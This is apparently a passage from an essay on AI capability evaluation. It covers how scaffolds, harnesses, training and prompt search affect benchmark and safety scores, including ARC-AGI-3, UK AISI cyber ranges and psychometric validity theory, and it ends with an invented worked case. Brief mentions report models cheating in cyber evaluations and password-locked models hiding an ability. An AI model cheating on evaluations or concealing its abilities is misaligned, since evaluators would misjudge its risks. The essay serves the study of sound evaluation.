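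Hahami and colleagues write that introspective ability can be "directly trained" and that training "unlocks latent self-monitoring capacity", which are different claims. Before training, the 1B model found the right sentence only 15.4% of the time at its best setting, so its answers gave little sign of a latent capacity. "Unlocks" fits the 3B and 8B models better, because both scored 100% at their best settings before training and then improved on average. For the 1B model, measuring how many bits the training supplied, as EDL does, would help show whether training created the ability or unlocked it.

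### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer checkable questions about themselves, then asking them questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether they are suffering. If a model becomes accurate on many kinds of checkable question, it may have learned to consult its internal states in general, and its answers to the uncheckable questions would then deserve some trust.

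Titchener had a similar problem. He could check his students' reports of the faint third note but not their reports of thoughts without images. Training may likewise create a model's report of suffering. A model that has learned to give definite answers about itself will probably give one when asked whether it suffers, and it could base that answer on what people have written about suffering. Agreement among several models with the same training would be no more convincing than agreement among Titchener's students.

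The proposal works only if training on one kind of question improves answers to another, and so far there is little evidence that it does. Plunkett and colleagues' models improved on new decisions, but they were still asked how heavily they weighed each attribute. Binder and colleagues' models did not consistently improve on most other tests of self-knowledge. The writers of a LessWrong post on training models to predict and explain their behavior know of no case where training in causal self-explanation has carried over to a genuinely new task.

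Models may not yet have been trained on a wide enough range of questions, and Plunkett and colleagues call for more varied training. Researchers could test whether this helps by leaving whole categories of checkable questions out of the training and seeing whether the model answers them accurately. Success would justify more trust in the model's reports about similar internal states. However, a question about suffering would still differ more from the checkable questions than they differ from each other.

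## Scaffolds in benchmarks and safety evaluations

Outside controlled experiments, evaluators rarely isolate one kind of help. They put a model in a scaffold, run a benchmark or a safety test, and report what the model and the scaffold achieve together. On a programming task, the scaffold might prompt the model to write a plan, run its code against tests, save its notes, and let it retry if the tests fail. It might also include a tip that the project keeps its settings in an unusual place. Unlike plans, tests, notes and retries, which help with many tasks, the tip helps only with this one, so a score that depends on it is poor evidence of how the model and scaffold would perform on other projects.

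### Self-correction with and without the answer key

In 2023, groups led by Geunwoo Kim and Noah Shinn reported that language models gave better answers when they reviewed their first attempt and tried again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that the software in these studies compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review once they matched. They ran the procedure with and without the answer key, allowing up to two revisions per answer. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

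| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised, with answer key (%) | Revised, without answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school math) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (combining facts) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

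Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. With the key, the loop ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so further attempts can only raise the score. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a different random option, up to twice, would fix half of GPT-3.5's mistakes on average and raise its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The real procedure reached 89.7%, so most of the gain could have come from retries without reflection, and the studies had in effect measured something close to pass@k.

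When GPT-3.5 reviewed its GSM8K answers without the answer key, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues tried other review prompts on two more models, and scores still fell.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested a scaffold in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate a problem. After two rounds, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate generated nine answers per problem, and a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

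In another task, a model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Reviewing its draft raised the share of concepts it covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. The first prompt hadn't made clear that the model had to use every concept, but the review prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% in its first draft, and reviewing lowered that to 75.1%.

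These results are for models from 2023 and shouldn't be read as a limit on current ones. Developers have since trained models to check their work as they go, like the small Qwen model that wrote "Wait" where there was something to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further when it played unfamiliar puzzle games and could run code. It wrote its own program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The game shows every player the result of each move, but not which move is right. An answer key would show that, but it is available only in a test.

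### Puzzle games with and without a harness

Those games come from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of colored cells, takes one action per turn, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares how many actions the player takes with how many people need. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

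When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The organizers had hired researchers to build scaffolds, which they call harnesses, for three of the public games. They then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% both ways.

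The organizers conclude that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. Their example doesn't quite fit, because the game with the 97.1% score isn't one of the three they name as targets. The harness apparently worked on one new game and failed completely on another, so the average of the two scores, about 49%, would be misleading for both games.

The Duck, a competition entry that ARC Prize later awarded first place, shows how much a harness can supply. A small open model plays by writing Python code. The harness runs the code, provides helper functions, and presents the board as an image, as a grid of characters, and through a zoom tool. Whoever built it had to know what kind of game the model would face. The organizers also released an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

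They wrote their rules to keep such help out of the official scores. Under the March rules, models had no tools and all got the same short prompt, which told them that they were playing a game and should try to win. The official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for the benchmark and all scores on the public games. Teams report their own results from custom harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, and the organizers don't normally verify them.

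But a plain harness affects the score too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it discarded the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them (compaction). With both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

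Neither setting contains information about the games; both preserve the model's own work. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

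| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

ARC Prize compares the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. When both columns use the same setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the first column and hardly affects them in the second, so conclusions about its effect also depend on the harness.

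ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because it considers them measures of different things. The Standard harness runs all models under the same conditions and leaves them to choose what to write down, while the Provider Adapter lets each model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

A model can also build much of its own scaffold. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, the evaluators gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote different tools for each game, including planners and checkers. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize still treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline could not run code.

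### Why safety evaluators add as much help as they can

Benchmark organizers try to stop scaffolds from inflating scores, while safety evaluators worry more about missing a dangerous ability. UK AISI's protocol therefore calls for "rigorous evaluation of models at the upper limit of their abilities". Its guidance on prompts and scaffolds is meant to ensure that researchers are "eliciting the full capabilities of the models we test".

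Under the protocol, evaluators can also vary the amount of help to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing budgets, from a novice to a well-equipped group. The institute also thinks that testing a current model with elaborate help may be a way to forecast what later models will do without using many resources. That forecast could be useful even if the scaffold created the ability, as long as later models acquire what the scaffold supplied.

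Raising the limit on an agent's compute is also a form of help. AISI has found that it changes the agent's measured capability and even how fast AI appears to be improving. On an earlier simulated attack with 32 steps, AISI let some models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Evaluators can still overestimate a model's capabilities, for example when it cheats. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder reports that when a model fails one of AISI's simulated attacks, the result can't show whether it lacked cyber skills or couldn't keep to a plan through a long operation. In the second case, a scaffold that supplied the plan could allow the model to succeed.

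Some definitions of dangerous capabilities rule out that kind of help. One of OpenAI's two criteria for rating a model's cyber abilities Critical is that the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". An evaluator who gives the model a plan would learn what a criminal with the same plan could do with the model, but wouldn't be testing this criterion.

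### The UK's hardest cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported a test that came close to this criterion. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier range and no planted way in. The models received an objective but no plan (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

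GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI observed the two successful models forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

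AISI got this result after switching off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Unlike most organizations' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also made a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected internal systems more easily than intended.

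Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable with respect to elicitation, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide might have produced faster or more ambitious attacks. But the results are a floor only for networks like this one, since active defenders or a fix to the configuration mistake could lower the success rate.

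GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the favorable conditions weren't enough by themselves, but the newer models may still have needed them. Extra access could be useless to a weaker model and essential to a stronger one. AISI could find out whether the newer models needed that access by fixing the mistake and running them again.

Results from other tests of the same model were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. This doesn't contradict AISI's perfect score, because the two evaluators used different targets. Both found a large improvement over the older model, and that finding depends less on the details of one network than the perfect score does.

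### What comparisons of scores cannot settle

Developers often design models and scaffolds together, so changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed may not isolate the scaffold's contribution. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. The 35.9-point gap for Astra at maximum effort could therefore mean that the Provider Adapter helped the model or that the Standard harness handicapped it. The scores fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires deciding what counts as part of the system.

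Joint design also makes it harder to rank models. Suppose company A's model scores 80% in A's scaffold and 60% in B's, while company B's model scores 60% in A's scaffold and 80% in B's. Each company can truthfully publish a comparison in which its own model wins by 20 points. Testing both models in both scaffolds shows that the ranking depends on the scaffold but doesn't establish which model is better, because a third scaffold could favor either one.

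Unequal effort by evaluators has a similar effect. AISI has estimated that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, AISI acknowledges that it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune them for the tests. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from the lack of tuning.

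Published results also leave out many scaffolds that didn't work. Suppose a model solves half of all tasks, and 20 teams each build a scaffold that makes no difference to it. If each team tests its scaffold on a fresh set of 100 tasks, luck alone will lift the top score to about 59% on average. If only the top-scoring team publishes, readers will see a nine-point gain from a scaffold that does nothing. UK AISI has its researchers report negative results, but mainly to one another, to avoid duplicating work. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, teams choose whether to submit a score, so readers can't tell how many other scaffolds the teams tried first.

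## How to defend the claim that an ability was revealed

To credit a score to a model, an evaluator has to rule out other explanations, such as the scaffold, the training examples or a lucky prompt. Psychologists have faced the same problem with tests of people since the 1950s. They have three main theories of what makes a test valid, and each would require different evidence from the evaluator.

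### What the theories of validity ask for

Nobody can directly observe how prone a person is to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed writing down a theory made up of laws that link anxiety to other things, which they call a nomological network, then checking whether test scores behave as the theory predicts. In their example, scores on a supposed anxiety test correlate .45 with ratings of how tense a student seems, .55 with the degree to which painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, so the test probably doesn't measure academic ambition.

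If coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, a prompt that raises a model's score on a coding benchmark should also help it with ordinary programming. But improvement in both doesn't show that the model already had the ability, because a prompt that taught it to program would have the same effect.

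Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focus on the conclusions people draw from a score. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) treats validity as a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane asks testers to write out the whole argument from a person's answers to the use of the score, including its assumptions, and then judge whether it is plausible. For the boy with the long division worksheet, the argument would be that he got 20 problems right with printed steps, so he can divide without them, so he is ready for a harder class. Writing this down makes it obvious that nobody has tested him without the steps.

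Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that such theories describe how people gather evidence for validity, not what validity is. Borsboom argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bathroom scale doesn't measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about .80.

This theory applies most directly to elicitation because the dispute is about what caused the score. The girl at the next desk can divide and the boy can't, but both get full marks on the worksheet. Their difference in ability would affect their marks on a blank sheet but doesn't on the worksheet, so the worksheet isn't a valid test of long division for these two pupils.

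Borsboom's condition is also easier to test on a model than on a person. Some theories treat general intelligence as unchangeable, and if they are right, no one can alter a person's intelligence to see whether the score changes. With a model, researchers can disable part of the network and ask the same question again.

However, Borsboom's conditions only concern the moment of the test. After a model has trained on 5,000 solved examples of a new cipher, it can decode the cipher, and this ability causes its high score. The test is valid, but the training created the ability. To claim that a method *revealed* an ability, an evaluator also has to show that the ability existed before they used the method.

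### The case for networks, and two replies

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's theory is the best one available for language models. Borsboom's theory requires an attribute such as reasoning to exist inside the model, but it is unclear what that would mean. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but not for reasoning as a whole. Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but say little about what reasoning is.

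Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down a network of how abilities relate to each other and to specific tasks before they build any benchmark. They could start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence and is related to working memory. They would build a test for each task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and check whether scores across many models correlate as the theory predicts. If not, they would revise the tests or the theory. Researchers can easily give the same models dozens of tests, which is hard to do with people.

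Borsboom's work suggests the reply that a weighted average of task scores is like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighborhood. Borsboom calls such a calculation indexing rather than measurement, because socioeconomic status doesn't cause income. An index of reasoning could still be useful, but it wouldn't identify anything in the model that an elicitation method could have revealed.

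Correlations between models can also come from differences in model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark correlations are often stand-ins for size. If bigger models do better at everything, almost any network that predicts positive correlations will fit. Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure should produce systematic correlations, so a fit is at least necessary. But a fit can't show whether a scaffold revealed or created an ability, because a scaffold that supplies a good plan on every test could raise all the scores together.

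A follower of Kane could reply that a nomological network explains what "reasoning" means but doesn't establish whether a score achieved with a scaffold supports a claim about the model alone. That inference needs its own evidence. Freiesleben accepts that the theories can complement each other, and notes that Kane also expects abstract constructs to need a network.

Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* separates evidence for what a score means from evidence for using it in a particular way. A score from testing a model with a scaffold may therefore justify restricting access to both, even if it doesn't show how much of the skill is the model's.

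In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Looking for the same ability with different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that a test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method of measuring it. To separate the two effects, researchers need to measure several traits by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods are very different, and they should agree more than measures of different traits do.

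One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only .13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected how much classmates liked the child overall. A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. The parts of one social intelligence test correlated less with each other than with matching parts of a test of general mental alertness.

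A language model's score can depend heavily on the test method. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a test of whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, could reason about someone's false belief. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it, so the first score didn't measure a general grasp of false beliefs.

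The methods also have to differ in the help they give. A boy who can't do long division will pass two worksheets that both print the steps, and the matching results will wrongly suggest that he can. Conflicting results can mislead too, because a password-locked model shows its ability under only one prompt. A conflict between methods counts against an ability only if each method had a fair chance of bringing it out.

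### A procedure

These ideas can be combined into five steps:

1. **Name the ability and the system.** "Solves school math problems with a scratchpad and no calculator" is a claim that someone can test. "Can reason" is not, until the evaluator says what would count.
2. **Write down what the method supplies.** This includes facts, steps, memory, feedback and extra attempts, as well as any knowledge of the right answers that went into choosing the prompt.
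3. **State what each explanation predicts.** Do this before running the test. If the ability existed already, which results should differ from those we would see if the method created it?
4. **Run the comparisons on which the predictions differ.** A comparison for which every explanation predicts the same result can't help to decide between them.
5. **Limit the claim to what survived.** If the ability appeared only with certain help or on one kind of question, say so.

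### A worked case

The following model and its results are invented. The model multiplies two-digit numbers in a single forward pass, using one of two strategies. For 49 × 51, it can multiply digit by digit, or it can start from 50 × 50 and subtract 1 to get 2,499. Researchers have found the group of components that carries out each strategy. They determine which strategy the model used on a question by disabling each group in turn and checking which change makes the answer wrong.

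They keep only questions that the model answers correctly and where exactly one group matters, with equal numbers for each strategy, so guessing gives 50%. Then they fine-tune the model on 2,000 questions labeled with the strategy it used. On 1,000 new questions, it names the right strategy 86% of the time. (The researchers check the strategies again after training, in case the training changed how the model multiplies.)

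The training supplied the names of the strategies, the form of the answer, and 2,000 examples of which numbers go with which strategy. There are at least three explanations for the score:

- **Revealed:** the model could already tell which strategy it was using and only had to learn how to say so.
- **New link:** training taught the model to turn signals from its own multiplication into a report.
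- **Clues:** training taught the model that numbers close to a multiple of ten usually go with rounding, so it can answer without drawing on its own processing.

On the last two explanations, training created the ability. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Comparison | Result (%) | Revealed | New link | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training, with the best of 200 prompts | 51 | Above 50 if a prompt can bring the ability out | About 50 | About 50 |
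| Same model trained on shuffled labels | 50 | Perhaps above 50 | About 50 | About 50 |
| Second model trained on the same data | 72 | Well below 86 | Well below 86 | About 86 |
| Random-weights copy trained on the same data | 56 | About 50 | About 50 | Above 50 if the clues are simple |
| Observer who sees only the question | 71 | Well below 86 | Well below 86 | About 86 |
| Trained model on a new kind of self-report | 64 (observer: 63) | Above the observer | About the same as the observer | About the same as the observer |
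| Reports that change when the researchers force the other strategy | 68 | Most | Most | Few |

Clues explain much of the score, because the second model gets 22 of the 36 points that separate the trained model from guessing. They don't explain all of it, because the 14-point gap between the two models is well above its margin of error, which is about 3.5 points with 1,000 questions. The observer, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the two numbers, does no better than the second model. So the trained model seems to have some privileged access to its strategy.

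The last row tests Borsboom's condition. The researchers disable the components for the strategy the model would have used, then count only the trials on which it switches to the other strategy and still answers correctly. The question hasn't changed, so clues in its numbers can't explain why the report changes on 68% of these trials. When the researchers disable the same number of randomly chosen components, 5% of reports change. They would still have to check that disabling the components affects the report only through the switch in strategy.

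It is harder to decide whether training revealed the ability or built a new link. In the new kind of self-report, the model says whether it remembered a historical date or worked it out from other dates. It does no better on this than an observer who sees only the question, so it hasn't shown a general ability to report how it gets its answers. No prompt brought out the ability before training, either. Both results favor a new link, but the prompts may have failed to bring out an ability to monitor its multiplication that the model already had.

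The amount of training needed is also evidence. If the model had reached 86% after ten examples, with a low excess description length (EDL), it would be more plausible that it already had the ability, and more plausible still if it had then scored 80% on the questions about dates. But if accuracy rises slowly over all 2,000 examples, it is more likely that training created a new link.

Two of the controls provide little evidence here. A random-weights network can't multiply, so its 56% must come from simple patterns in the digits, but a network that can barely learn would also miss subtler clues. The result with shuffled labels fits all three explanations.

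The researchers can therefore claim that, after training on 2,000 labeled examples, the model reports which of two strategies it used to multiply two-digit numbers, and does so more accurately than an outsider who sees only the question. This result doesn't show that training revealed an ability to introspect.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

The researchers tried 200 prompts for the untrained model on 100 practice questions and picked the best one. It scored 64% on those questions but 51% on 1,000 new ones. The practice score alone would have suggested a hidden ability.

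We should expect this drop if the model is guessing. If *m* useless prompts are each tried on *n* questions, and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about

$$p + z_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where *p* is the accuracy expected from guessing, and *zₘ* is how far above average the best of *m* random scores tends to be, in standard deviations. For 200 prompts, *zₘ* is about 2.75. With 100 questions, the best useless prompt will therefore score about 64%. With 1,000 questions, it will score about 54%.

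So evaluators should choose prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. Lin recommends this when researchers use a model to code text, and lists reporting only the best case as a common failure. Testing on new questions gives an unbiased score for the chosen prompt, but doesn't ensure that it was the best one. With 100 practice questions, a useless prompt would usually score higher by luck than a prompt with a true accuracy of 60%, but with 1,000, the better prompt would almost always score highest.

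The search also has to be equally thorough for every model in a comparison. If the researchers tried 200 prompts on the trained model and only one on the other, some of the gap between the models could come from the extra searching.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, can move accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore report the range of scores as well as the best one. If one prompt in 200 works on new questions, the model can do the task with that prompt, but someone using an ordinary prompt will probably see it fail.

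### Controls that hide a real ability

A control can also be too strict. About half of the shuffled labels are wrong, so training on them penalizes correct reports and could teach a model that knows its strategy to answer at random. A less strict control would train the model on two-choice questions about something else, such as which of two words came first in a sentence. This would give it practice with the form of the answer without discouraging accurate reports.

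The second model can also be misleading if it behaves too much like the first. Suppose the two models use the same strategy on 90% of questions. If the second model learned to report its *own* strategy perfectly, it would be right about the first model 90% of the time. The first model would then appear to have no special access to its strategy, even though both models were reporting accurately on themselves. Researchers can avoid this mistake by looking at the questions on which the two models use different strategies.

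A real ability can also go undetected when the observer does very well, as in Nisbett and Wilson's study, because the model has little room to do better. Researchers can focus on questions where the observer does little better than chance, as long as they choose those questions with one set of data and test the model on another. A model that beats the observer only on these hard questions may still have a real ability, but researchers should report that it appeared only there.

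### When there may be no fact to find

When the model multiplies 47 × 52, it may combine both strategies, so that disabling either group of components spoils the result. In that case, the question of which strategy it used has no answer. The researchers reasonably left such cases out, but this means their 86% doesn't apply to those cases. If they had to leave out most problems, "the strategy the model used" would be a poor description of how it multiplies.

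The problem is worse for a word like "introspection", because people disagree about what it means. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggressiveness, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't. Borgstede and Eggert go further and regard appeals to validity as unscientific folk psychology, according to Ramminger and Jacobs in *Exploring perspectives on validity in conceptual psychometrics*.

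Under Borsboom's theory, nobody can measure an attribute that doesn't exist. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to give up talk of capabilities for that reason, because such talk can help people describe and predict what models do. That is a good defense of using the word "reasoning", but it doesn't help someone who claims that a prompt revealed reasoning, because that claim requires something to have been there before the prompt.

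An evaluator can often avoid the dispute by making a narrower claim, such as that the multiplication model's report usually changes when its strategy does. People can agree on this even if they disagree about whether the model introspects.
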